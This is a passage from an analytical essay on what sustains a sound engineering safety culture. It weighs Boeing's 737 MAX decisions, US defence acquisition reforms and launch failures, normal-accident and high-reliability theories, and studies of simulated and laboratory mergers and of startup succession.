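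The clearest case of someone asking Boeing to stop production comes from the 737 plant near Seattle. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the programme's general manager about tired workers and defects, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson said the military would halt production in such conditions. By Pierson's account the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization," and production then sped up. The exchange shows priorities at the plant, but it does not explain the crashes, because Pierson's complaint was about assembly and MCAS was a design problem.

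Boeing did act on some hazards. It fixed a fuel switch that had shut down an engine on a test flight in 2016, though some senior managers were reluctant to do so. It also suspended MAX test flights in May 2017, just before the first delivery, when the engine maker reported possibly defective discs.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and its evidence is much stronger on the MAX than on the merger. They had nearly 550,000 pages of Boeing's records on the MAX and interviewed the managers in charge, but for the merger they relied on press accounts and on current and former employees who had come to them with complaints. They made no comparable study of how Boeing had built the 777.

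### Was it the merger?

The 2012 simulator test came more than 15 years after the merger. Much else changed in that time, and some of Boeing's faults predated the merger.

Boeing had at least one dispute very like the one over MCAS before the 1997 merger, which is some evidence against the view that the merger destroyed a sound culture. Boeing 737s crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people. Accident investigators eventually concluded that a jammed valve had probably turned the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command. Boeing had spent years arguing that the evidence pointed to the Pittsburgh crew. Its production was not always well run before the merger either. Boeing had already begun rushing to raise output, and just after the merger the rush left it so short of parts and trained workers that it halted two assembly lines for about a month.

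These cases show that the old Boeing was fallible, but they are too few to show whether it failed as often as Boeing did after the merger. Finding out would require counting how many safety objections engineers raised on the 777 and on the MAX, and how many were overruled because of cost or schedule. The necessary records for the 777 are not public.

Boeing also chose the merger. Condit negotiated it, kept Stonecipher as his deputy and moved the headquarters, so Boeing's leaders may already have wanted a company more focused on financial results. If so, similar changes would have come without McDonnell Douglas. Comparing what Boeing's board measured and rewarded in 1995 with what it measured in 1999 would test this. Condit was an engineer, as was Dennis Muilenburg, a career Boeing employee who was chief executive during both crashes. Having an engineer as chief executive was evidently not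 enough to protect the culture.

A broader version of the same objection blames shareholder pressure on all American companies. If it is right, large manufacturers that never merged should have drifted the same way, and the ethics consultants' remark about candour fits that prediction. Stonecipher and McNerney had both spent much of their careers at General Electric, then the most admired company on Wall Street, so these ideas may have come from outside McDonnell Douglas. Airbus is a partial comparison because European governments held large stakes in it. It still delivered its A380 about two years late after design offices in different countries used incompatible software, but that was a production failure and involved no concealed hazard.

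These two objections weaken the story about McDonnell Douglas more than they weaken the view that owners' goals decide. If Boeing's own board wanted higher returns, or if every board did, the owners still decided. The merger would then matter mainly because it brought in managers willing to act on that wish sooner.

Competition from Airbus explains the timing of the MAX better than the merger does, because Boeing reversed its plans within months of the A320neo's success with American Airlines. It also explains some of the haste. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests to save money. Competition would lead a company to economise where customers benefit or won't notice, but it doesn't explain why Boeing kept quiet about a broken alert after it had already sold thousands of the aircraft. Airbus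 was under the same pressure with the A320neo, so comparing how the two companies handled objections from their own engineers at the time would show how much of Boeing's conduct resulted from competition.

The last rival explanation is delegation, in which a regulator lets a company's own employees certify its products on the regulator's behalf. The FAA had delegated this work for more than 50 years, but a programme it created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009 gave manufacturers much more control over these employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 90 per cent of these employees felt comfortable raising undue pressure with their managers, but 39 per cent said they had experienced it and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four of the Boeing employees with this certification role knew about the 10-second test.

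FAA managers sometimes overruled their engineers in Boeing's favour. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet would have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash. Its draft review in early 2019 found that Boeing had broken no rules.

Delegation explains why nobody outside Boeing caught the error, but Boeing's engineers had already made it and argued about it among themselves. If delegation were the main cause, other manufacturers with the same powers should have hidden similar hazards, but the House committee did not examine any of them. An expert panel later reported to the FAA that there was a disconnect over safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and other employees, which points to a problem inside the company as well as in the rules.

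The most useful comparison may be with another Boeing aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker built for the US Air Force. Its version of MCAS compares two sensors and gives way when the pilot moves the controls against it. The tanker had the same shareholders and top managers as the MAX. The comparison is imperfect because the tanker is a different aircraft, designed by a different team. But it does show that the owners' goals had not made a safer design impossible. One obvious difference between the two programmes was the customer.

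## The view that the customer decides: US defence acquisition reforms

On the view that the customer decides, a contractor stays rigorous while it sells to an informed customer, one able to judge its work, and grows careless when that customer stops checking. Who runs or owns the contractor matters less. The US Air Force, which bought Boeing's KC-46 tanker, has its own engineers and test pilots, whereas airlines that bought the 737 MAX relied mainly on Boeing and on the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

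An informed customer can catch mistakes, and it may also help the contractor's more careful engineers win arguments with their managers. An engineer who wants another test can say that the Air Force will ask for the result, and under many contracts the Air Force will pay for the test. Once the Air Force stops asking, the engineer has to persuade the manager without that support.

US military space programmes worked on this principle for more than 30 years. Thomas Taverney, a former vice commander of Air Force Space Command, described the arrangement in an essay for SpaceNews. General Bernard Schriever, who began setting it up in 1954, gave government programme managers the final decision and held them accountable for the result. The private company TRW made sure satellites, ground stations and receivers from different contractors worked together. From 1960 the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit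 that works for the government, supplied specialists who understood each part in depth. The Pentagon dismantled much of this system in the 1990s, then rebuilt a good part of it after a run of expensive failures.

### Fewer sellers and fewer people to check them

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest defence companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he asked Aspin why they were there. Aspin replied that Augustine would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed the guests a graph of how many companies the shrinking budget could support. He encouraged them to merge, and the Pentagon offered to reimburse some of their restructuring costs. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed two years later.

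*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) argues that the dinner gets too much of the blame for what followed. A Pentagon official had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Later research found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they did defence spending. The industry was already concentrated, and in 1989 the four largest makers of space boosters had 97 per cent of that business.

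Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, puts more weight on the government's loss of its own staff. In 1995 the chairman of the House procurement subcommittee complained that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers". Congress cut 15,000 acquisition jobs and asked for a plan to cut up to a quarter of the total. The acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999.

An earlier contract at Fort Eustis in Virginia shows how such cuts can leave a buyer unable to take work back. In 1982 Northrop won the base's support work, including food, laundry and transport, by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimate for government employees. The contract eventually cost $600,000 more than those employees would have. By then the government had let them go, so it could not bid for the next contract.

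Mergers and staff cuts both weaken a customer. A buyer with only two suppliers cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere. Breaking Defense reported that Perry himself later told reporters the dominant companies had brought "less effective competition". Industry leaders who welcomed the mergers had given a similar warning in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*. In the space sector, the government also lost a source of advice when larger contractors absorbed independent integrators such as TRW, whose job had been to check how other companies' work fitted together.

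### Perry's case for reform

Perry had good reasons to change how the Pentagon bought things. *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox, 2011), an Army history, summarises the paper Perry presented to Congress in February 1994, six days after he became defense secretary. Perry argued that the department was losing access to the newest technology, could not buy from ordinary commercial companies and paid too much to do business. Military specifications covered fruitcake and dog combs as well as weapons. One factory had to follow eight soldering specifications, five for the government and three for commercial clients, and train its workers in all of them.

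On 29 June 1994 Perry ordered programme managers to use military specifications and standards only as a last resort, and only with a waiver. Until then, they had needed permission to use commercial ones. He preferred performance specifications, which define what a product must do and leave the method to the manufacturer. The next year his acquisition chief, Paul Kaminski, told contract inspectors to rely "almost exclusively on contractor self-governance" once a company had shown that its processes were stable.

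The old system of close supervision had not controlled costs or schedules well. Reig (2000), in *Baselining Acquisition Reform*, examined large programmes that finished development between July 1992 and July 1996, before the changes could have affected them. On average, they ran 46 per cent over cost and 81 per cent over schedule. The equipment mostly worked when the services tested it, with an average score equivalent to 84 per cent.

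Reported savings come mostly from individual programmes. The reformers' showpiece was the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It was a pilot for the new methods, and the Air Force, which had wanted to pay at most $40,000 a kit, paid about half that. Hanks, Axelband and colleagues (2005), in *Reexamining Military Acquisition Reform*, interviewed Army programme staff. One said that reform had "saved a lot of dollars", and another described replacing five welding processes with one. A group in another interview agreed that reform had made nothing faster, better or cheaper. Hanks and colleagues did not measure costs or schedules, so they could not settle the disagreement.

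Light supervision works well for a guidance kit because the Air Force can drop dozens of them on a range and refuse to buy more if a design fails. It is less suitable for a satellite, which may be one of only five and which nobody can repair once it is in orbit.

### Total System Performance Responsibility

The reformers went further in space programmes, with a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility. The government wrote a short statement of what the system had to do. One main contractor chose the design, combined the parts and took responsibility for whether the system worked. Small government teams moved from "oversight", in which their engineers could direct the work, to "insight", in which they mostly watched it.

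The policy had some logic, because a contractor with full responsibility for the design can't blame a failure on the government's decisions. But a company can take full responsibility only for losses it can pay for, and no company could make up for a missing warning satellite. The short statements of work also left room for argument about what the contractor owed. An Army official told Hanks and colleagues that his side had left one contract vague to move quickly. He said the contractor was using the vagueness to charge for changes, and the government was "spending dearly" for it.

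Taverney writes that some people complained about the change and lost their positions, and that the government gave up the technical skill it would have needed to notice trouble. His essay is an opinion piece, and he spent his career in the system he defends, but official reviewers reached much the same conclusion.

### The launch failures and the Young panel

A Titan IV rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in August 1998, when damaged wiring interrupted power to its guidance system. On 9 April 1999 another Titan IV left a missile-warning satellite in a useless orbit, because tape around a connector had kept two sections of its upper stage from separating properly. Three weeks later a third stranded a communications satellite because someone had entered -0.1992476 instead of -1.992476 in the flight software. Engineers at the launch site noticed odd readings before launch, but nobody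 pursued them far enough to find the mistake.

In *Mission Assurance*, Pawlikowski counts five major US launch failures in the late 1990s, including these three, and values the lost Air Force and intelligence payloads at more than $3 billion. She was deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. In November 1999, a review led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, criticised how acquisition reform had changed mission assurance and recommended returning to earlier methods.

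Total System Performance Responsibility probably did not cause the Titan losses. Hanks and colleagues date the formal initiative to 1998, and the Titan IV was a much older programme. More plausible causes are the government's staff cuts and the approaching end of the Titan line, which gave experienced people a reason to move to its successor. Tape on a connector and a misplaced decimal point are the kind of errors that a second person checking the work catches, whether that person works for the customer or the contractor.

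The broader inquiry came in 2003, when a panel led by Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, examined both open and classified space programmes. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), found that cost had replaced mission success as the main driver in managing these programmes. Managers faced far less scrutiny over technical performance than over spending. To save money, designers had left out backup options that earlier satellites carried.

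The panel used an example to argue that this was a false economy. If the government buys 20 launches at $500 million each, it should expect to lose two at 90 per cent reliability and one at 95 per cent. If raising reliability costs $25 million a launch, the total is $500 million, which is the price of the launch saved. The government breaks even and has one more satellite in orbit. The panel did not show that $25 million a launch would raise reliability by five percentage points, which is the difficult part in practice.

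It also described what happens when a customer cannot judge a bid. The company already doing the work lost more than 90 per cent of recent space competitions. That company knew what the work cost, while its rivals could be more optimistic, and the government often cut its budget to match the winner's price. Costs on most programmes were likely to grow by 50 to 100 per cent from the day the contract was signed. The panel called SBIRS High, a set of missile-warning satellites, a case study in how not to run a space programme. It considered the Future Imagery Architecture programme impossible to carry out as contracted. Boeing had won that work from Lockheed Martin, and the government cancelled Boeing's optical satellites in 2005.

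The panel also found problems in the customer's own culture. Many programme managers stayed for less than two years. Some had avoided reporting serious problems, and superiors had discouraged them from raising concerns. These findings complicate the view that the customer decides, because if a contractor's habits depend on its customer, something else must preserve the customer's habits. A manager who leaves after 20 months will rarely still be in the post when the satellite fails, whereas a director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years.

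The panel cited a study by Steve Pavlica and William Tosney of the Aerospace Corporation, which found significantly more mission-critical failures in satellite systems developed after 1995 than in earlier ones. This is the most direct evidence that quality fell when the customer withdrew. But budgets were falling and companies were merging in the same years, and the Aerospace Corporation is paid to provide the checks that the reformers cut. The corporation has also published a more favourable assessment, *Urgent Space Development Responds To Past Acquisition Reforms* (2019), which concluded that each of six periods of reform had succeeded on its own terms.

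### How mission assurance came back

The Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office began by changing what they paid for. They had been buying each launch on the new Atlas V and Delta IV rockets at a fixed commercial price, so a company had to pay for extra engineering out of its profit. Later, they paid a fixed price for the rocket and labour for each launch, with a bonus for success. Under a separate contract, they reimbursed the cost of keeping engineers, facilities and data available however many launches took place.

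They also made one officer, the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center, responsible for certifying that each rocket was fit to fly. A separate team reported to that commander on whether the contractor and the programme office had done their checks properly. Military officers changed posts often, but Aerospace Corporation engineers could stay with a programme for most of its development. By 2008 each launch involved certifying more than 2,000 individual items.

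Pawlikowski gives the example of an engine bearing that failed in several test firings. Aerospace Corporation specialists traced the failures to a change to a weaker material, made worse by low pressure in a gearbox during the first firing. The Air Force then screened the engines waiting to fly, had bearings changed where necessary and made the pressure check standard. Without the explanation from the customer's specialists, the contractor might have responded to the failed tests by replacing the bearing with another just like it.

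Pawlikowski described the recent launch record as unprecedented, and it continued after she wrote. Between 2003 and the end of 2025, rockets in the programme that began with Atlas V and Delta IV made roughly 100 national security launches without losing an operational satellite, although one in 2007 left its payload in a lower orbit than planned. If each launch had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be less than 1 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would be 37 per cent. The true reliability was therefore probably well above the figures in the Young panel's example.

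The record also survived a merger. In December 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses into a joint company, United Launch Alliance, which left the government with only one supplier for its largest launches. The owners and managers changed, but the same customer kept asking the same questions. This fits the customer view better than anything else in the history of military space.

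SpaceX's Falcon 9 is the best evidence against giving the customer's influence too much weight. It flew more than 300 times without a failure between early 2017 and July 2024, and many of those flights carried SpaceX's own satellites, with no outside customer. The company learned by flying often, recovering its boosters and examining them. SpaceX did have informed customers too, since the military and NASA reviewed Falcon 9 closely for their own missions. But those reviews covered perhaps one flight in ten, so they cannot easily explain the reliability of the rest unless they changed how the company built every rocket.

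### The 2025 overhaul and the test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced another overhaul of defence buying on 7 November 2025. He argued for speed, saying that a weapon that met 85 per cent of the need now was better than a perfect one that never arrived. The plan favours commercial products and puts groups of related programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives", who can trade cost, schedule and performance against one another.

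General Dale White defended the new powers in *Acquisition Reform*, a discussion hosted by the Air & Space Forces Association. He wanted officials to decide in real time and to measure themselves by mission outcomes instead of acquisition outcomes. Ainsworth (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Space Force buyers now prioritised commercial technologies in all their contracting. RAND's *Getting Space Acquisition Right* agrees that traditional space programmes are too slow for a rapidly changing threat, but warns that the faster routes could bring unidentified risks to mission assurance.

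The overhaul gives decisions to portfolio executives, who are government officials, whereas the 1990s reforms gave them to contractors under Total System Performance Responsibility. The Young panel had also asked for programme managers with more authority. But officials with authority still need accurate information, and six months before the overhaul Hegseth had cut one of their main sources of it.

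The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials that show whether a weapon works in the hands of ordinary troops. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Hegseth said this would save more than $300 million a year.

Congress has protected the office before. In 1994 a draft of the main reform law would have let the Pentagon skip operational tests that it considered too slow or expensive. According to Fox, Senate reformers called this the "Mack-truck loophole", and the final law left the testing requirements largely intact. In 2025 Congress supported much of Hegseth's overhaul in its annual defence act, but major programmes still have to go through independent testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee also asked the Government Accountability Office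 (GAO) to review the cuts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. That is nearly six programmes for each remaining civilian post, although military staff and outside analysts share the work. The people who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings as a result. A stoppage on a support contract had also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

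The staff were especially worried that the services could avoid some tests by using the "middle tier", a faster route for programmes they want to prototype or field quickly. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes, since an office confined to its legal duties may have to leave them out. The office has also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, for several reasons.

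GAO's evidence comes largely from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. It shows that the office knows less than it did, but it doesn't yet show that any weapon is worse. Flaws in weapons may take years to appear, and with fewer testers some will take longer to find.

### When checking does harm

Heavy supervision can damage engineering as well as delay it. Engineers learn by making decisions and dealing with the results. If a customer dictates the method and must approve every change, a contractor has less need for people with judgement and more need for people to handle paperwork. Perry's complaint about commercial companies was partly about skill, because the firms with the newest knowledge avoided defence work. Fox reports that closer scrutiny in the 1980s exposed fraud and waste but also made the system more rigid, which typically raised unit costs and lengthened production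 schedules.

In one example Army staff gave Hanks and colleagues, the Army had fired more than 300 rockets to qualify the launcher and rocket pods of its tracked M270 system. When it later put the same launcher and pods on a wheeled truck, the testers wanted to fire over 700 more, according to the staff. If that is accurate, the testers either knew of a danger in the truck that the staff did not mention, or were applying a rule without thinking about what had changed.

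The number of overseers is a poor guide to how informed a customer is. The few officials who bought the U-2 from Skunk Works could settle a technical question quickly, but the Army's much larger Cheyenne staff had no comparable authority. Removing three-quarters of a test office's staff might even improve it if the most capable quarter stayed and kept to the programmes they understood, but the staff who spoke to GAO described the opposite.

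Most of the evidence that supervision destroys skill, as opposed to wasting time and money, consists of stories like these. A better study would follow engineers at one company who moved between closely supervised military work and commercial work, and compare how often each group found serious design faults before the first test.

### Catching errors or changing habits

A customer's checks could improve every product it buys without changing the contractor's culture at all. The two effects predict different things.

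| What to compare | If checks only catch errors | If checks also shape the culture |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found by the same number of inspectors each year | Stay about level | Fall |
| The company's work for customers who check less | Noticeably worse | Nearly as good |
| Quality after the inspectors leave | Drops at once | Drops slowly |
| Who first reports serious faults | Mostly the customer | Mostly the contractor's own staff |

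Boeing's Air Force tanker and its 737 MAX airliner suggest that a demanding customer catches errors in its own aircraft rather than changing the manufacturer's engineering culture. The tanker had a safer version of MCAS, but Boeing did not use it on the 737 MAX. Even on the tanker, the Air Force twice stopped accepting deliveries in early 2019 because workers had left tools and debris inside the aircraft. Boeing's factory staff knew that the Air Force would inspect the tankers and still sent out some that failed.

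The Newport News shipyard is better evidence that culture matters, because the company reported its own welders. But the Navy can demand weld records, so the managers may have reported them only because they expected the Navy to find out. Distinguishing honesty from fear of discovery would require cases where a contractor reported faults that the customer had no realistic chance of finding.

Satellites take so long to build that the record from the 1990s doesn't show whether quality fell suddenly or slowly after inspectors left. The test office's cuts offer another chance to find out. The Pentagon could compare programmes that have left the office's list with those that have stayed, recording how many serious faults each contractor reports before delivery and how many troops find afterwards. The comparison would be fair only for programmes that left the list for reasons unrelated to their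 quality, and somebody would have to start collecting the figures before the people who remember the old numbers retire.

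## The view that culture explains little, and what experiments and larger samples show

Leaders, experienced staff, formal authority, owners and customers are competing answers to the question of what keeps a sound engineering culture going. Sceptics reject the question, and their argument has four premises:

1. Serious accidents are so rare that a clean record, or a bad one, reveals little about an organisation's habits.
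2. Investigators look hard for cultural faults only after an accident, and because they know how things turned out they nearly always find some.
3. The same faults exist in many places where nothing has gone wrong.
4. Once investigators have accounted for the equipment, the rules and the money, they use "culture" as a name for whatever they still can't explain.

If all four are true, blaming an accident on a decayed culture adds no information beyond the fact that the accident happened.

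### The case against culture

Inspectors can judge a plant very differently after an accident, as they did at Union Carbide. In December 1984, a gas leak at the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The sociologist Silbey (2009) recounts in *Taming Prometheus* that a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months after the Bhopal leak, a similar accident happened at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. Government inspectors had earlier found that plant in good working order. After the accident, they called it "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of long-standing violations, most of which must have existed at the earlier inspection.

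Habits that investigators blame for an accident may also be common at sites that had no accident. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, BP listed worker fatigue among the root causes. Workers at BP refineries that had no major accident were also tired.

The concept of safety culture is itself hard to pin down. The IAEA's definition requires attention in proportion to a hazard's significance, but Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, pointed out that the hard part is working out that significance, which is obvious after an accident. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that narrowing "culture" to "safety culture" risks losing the rigour that made the idea useful to anthropologists. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) traces a long dispute between functionalist writers, who broadly treat culture as something managers can measure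 and adjust, and interpretive writers, who treat it as the meanings people give to their work. Surveys, such as the misleading one on Snorre A, are a functionalist method.

Silbey's main complaint is political. She found no references to "safety culture" in newspapers or journals before 1980, about 570 in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. She argues that in those decades governments and courts were weakening the regulators, unions, insurers and lawsuits that had given companies reasons to prevent accidents, and that talk of culture then shifted responsibility to individuals, often those with the least power. The inquiry into the 1988 train collision near Clapham Junction in London found faulty equipment and lax management, but the judge's advice on culture concerned workers' recruitment, training and overtime.

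Silbey only partly agrees with the sceptics. She doesn't deny that shared habits exist or matter, but she thinks of them as the setting in which people act, which managers can't adjust at will. She expects safer technology from organisations in which groups with different interests can check one another, a position close to the case for formal authority.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

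The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents almost without reference to culture. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something fails.

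The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, had both properties. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. From another instrument they concluded that the reactor system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

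Perrow argued that in any system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine faster than people can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. He thought better habits couldn't prevent them, and extra safety devices might make them more likely by adding complexity. He therefore wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

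Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed their safety record to backups, intensive training, constant learning and letting the people on the spot decide. This explanation became high-reliability theory. Karl Weick and colleagues added mental habits to it, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

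The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons command, which should have suited high-reliability theory because it was disciplined, isolated from outside pressure, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Silbey's summary, Sagan found repeated near misses in declassified records, and very little learning from them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, aircraft took off with armed nuclear weapons that a single pilot could have detonated, although the safety rules relied on at least two people. Rivalry between and within the military services, and fear of publicity, led officers to hide what had gone wrong.

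One of the backups caused a near miss. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air so that the country could retaliate even if an attack destroyed its missiles. On 21 January 1968 one of them crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. Planners had written at least ten scenarios for an unintended detonation, and none matched this crash.

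Sagan's evidence against high-reliability theory is not decisive enough to support Silbey's conclusion that he discredited it. Engineers had designed the bombs so that a crash would not set off a nuclear explosion, and at Thule the design worked. Luck, that kind of engineering or both could explain why there was no accidental nuclear explosion. La Porte also protested that the Berkeley group had never promised accident-free organisations, and had only asked how some organisations do better than anyone would expect.

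Silbey's stronger objection is that supporters of the theory changed it when it faced problems. Early versions ruled out learning by trial and error and held that the organisation should be closed to outside pressure, while later ones valued both trial and error and openness. But Perrow's theory is just as hard to refute, because it allows any number of years without an accident before the one it predicts. The nuclear navy has run complex, tightly coupled machines for thousands of reactor-years since Rickover left, and a follower of Perrow can always reply that it has been lucky so far.

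### What defenders can say in reply

Some of the best evidence about culture predates the accident it helps explain, so hindsight could not have shaped it. Boeing's test pilot called the result of a mistaken MCAS activation "catastrophic" six years before the first 737 MAX crash. Employees on Snorre A questioned the control of the well before the gas came up. Perrow's theory explains hazards that nobody could have foreseen better than it explains hazards that one person reported and another dismissed.

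Many accidents fall between these two types. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner liner. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, but according to Perin no engineer had considered that the deposits they left could corrode the vessel. The plant's tolerance of leaks looks like normalization of deviance, while the failure to foresee the corrosion looks more like the kind of surprise Perrow described.

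A habit can also cause accidents even if it is common at sites that have had none. Suppose it triples a site's yearly risk of a major accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Ten sites with the habit would still have a 97 per cent chance of going a year without a major accident among them. Finding tired workers at BP refineries that had no major accident therefore does not show that fatigue is harmless.

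The same arithmetic also supports the sceptic's case. To detect a tripling of risk from accident counts at the usual standard of statistical proof, researchers would need roughly 7,000 site-years (one site observed for one year) with the habit and 7,000 without it. Hardly any industry has records on that scale for plants that are otherwise alike.

Defenders of cultural explanations have sometimes claimed too much. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to popularise the idea of safety culture, wrote in 1997 that an ideal safety culture keeps an organisation moving towards safety whatever its leaders' personalities or commercial worries. A year later, in *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) listed the character of the leadership among the influences on how real safety cultures develop, which fits the cases of succession better.

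A sceptic can still reasonably discount the warnings in Boeing's files, because any large project will contain objections that managers overruled, and many of them turn out to be wrong. To show that dismissing warnings distinguishes bad organisations from good ones, someone would have to count the dismissed warnings on aircraft that never crashed, and companies seldom release those records.

Accidents are rare, but researchers can instead study things that happen often, such as slow work, resignations and business failures. None of the studies below measured a safety decision. They test whether shared habits have an effect that someone who doesn't know the outcome can detect, and how a merger or a change of leader affects those habits.

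### Two private languages

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, the economists Weber and Camerer created very small cultures in the laboratory and then merged them. Each "firm" consisted of two students, a manager and an employee, who both had the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, the experimenters gave the manager eight of the pictures in order. The manager described them, and the employee had to pick out the same eight in the same order. Both earned more money the faster they finished.

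At first the descriptions were long. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes, their hair and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds called the picture "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor one of the figures resembled. The average time fell from 249 seconds in round 1 to 48 seconds in round 20.

The experimenters then merged pairs of firms. One manager kept the job and described pictures to two employees at once, one from each firm. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. Over the first five rounds after the merger it was 111 seconds, up from 52 over the last five before it, and all 11 merged firms slowed down. By the last five rounds it had fallen to 61 seconds. The manager's old partner slowed down too, because the manager was busy explaining. The extra person did not cause the slowdown, since groups of three that had worked together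 from the start were as fast as pairs.

Before the merger, the students predicted the average time over the ten rounds after it. They could see both firms' past times, and a good prediction could earn a bonus. On average they predicted 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. They were used to 52 seconds, so they had expected about half of the slowdown that occurred. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

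They also blamed one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees from the acquired firm gave their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. People rated the new employee lower than familiar colleagues, even when they recognised that the new employee had the harder task. In one session, a manager kept describing a picture by its coffee mugs to an employee whose old firm had identified it by the cupboard in the background. When she asked about a cupboard, the annoyed manager told her just to look for the mugs.

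The experiment is a useful baseline for real mergers because performance fell without any conflict over goals, money or standards. People simply had different words for the same picture. An engineer who calls a test result "marginal" might have the same trouble in a newly merged company if new colleagues use the word for something harmless. But the students' "culture" was only a code with no values, and nobody had to decide whether to stop work. Weber and Camerer acknowledge that it captures only one facet of a real culture.

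After the merger, three people did work that had taken four. If each person was paid the same wage, the merged firms became cheaper than the original ones from the sixth round onwards.

### A simulated merger

Carroll and Harrison adapted their 1991 simulation of hiring, socialisation and exits to study how quickly two workforces become alike after one firm buys another. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the strongest influences were careful hiring, socialisation by management and "alienation", the tendency of employees who don't fit to leave voluntarily.

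The simulated workforces became alike sooner when the buyer was much larger than the firm it bought. Shrinking after the merger also sped this up, while growth slowed it, presumably because a growing firm keeps adding newcomers who fit neither culture. But the culture took longer to recover from the merger in firms that grew or shrank than in firms that stayed the same size.

Carroll urged caution about treating these results as advice to make misfits uncomfortable until they resign, because the effect depends on the model's assumptions and other methods might be more attractive. Doing so could also harm an engineering culture. If the buyer cares less about testing, the misfits will include the engineers who insist on tests, and the merger will look like a success once they have gone.

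### Changing the founder's terms

The best evidence on less famous successions comes from a Stanford project on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues asked founders what model they had in mind for employing people, then asked the current chief executive the same question. They coded the answers on three points: what would attach people to the firm (interesting work, a sense of belonging or money), how the firm would choose them (for skills, potential or fit) and how it would control their work (through peers, professional norms, formal procedures or the boss's direct orders).

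Five combinations were common. The "engineering" model was the most common and combined interesting work, hiring for skills and control by peers. "Star" firms hired people with high potential and left them alone, and "commitment" firms relied on belonging and fit. The other two were "bureaucracy" and "autocracy".

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) followed the firms until June 2001 to see which failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished or was sold on terms that commentators described as a failure. They had full information for 154 firms, 28 of which failed. They also tracked the market value of 42 firms that went public. The table compares firms by what had already changed, adjusting for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions.

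| Earlier change | Firms | Rate of failure | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 1 (baseline) | Baseline |
| New employment model only | 33 | 3.3 times | 5% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times (no clear difference) | 1% lower (no clear difference) |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 3% lower |

The group sizes come from a slightly larger sample of 156 firms. Neither kind of change clearly affected a firm's chance of going public.

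These results count against a simple version of the view that leaders preserve a culture. Bringing in an outsider did no detectable harm if the founder's model stayed in place, and changing the model was dangerous even without an outsider. The results fit the case of Skunk Works reasonably well. Ben Rich changed what the unit built but kept Johnson's way of running it.

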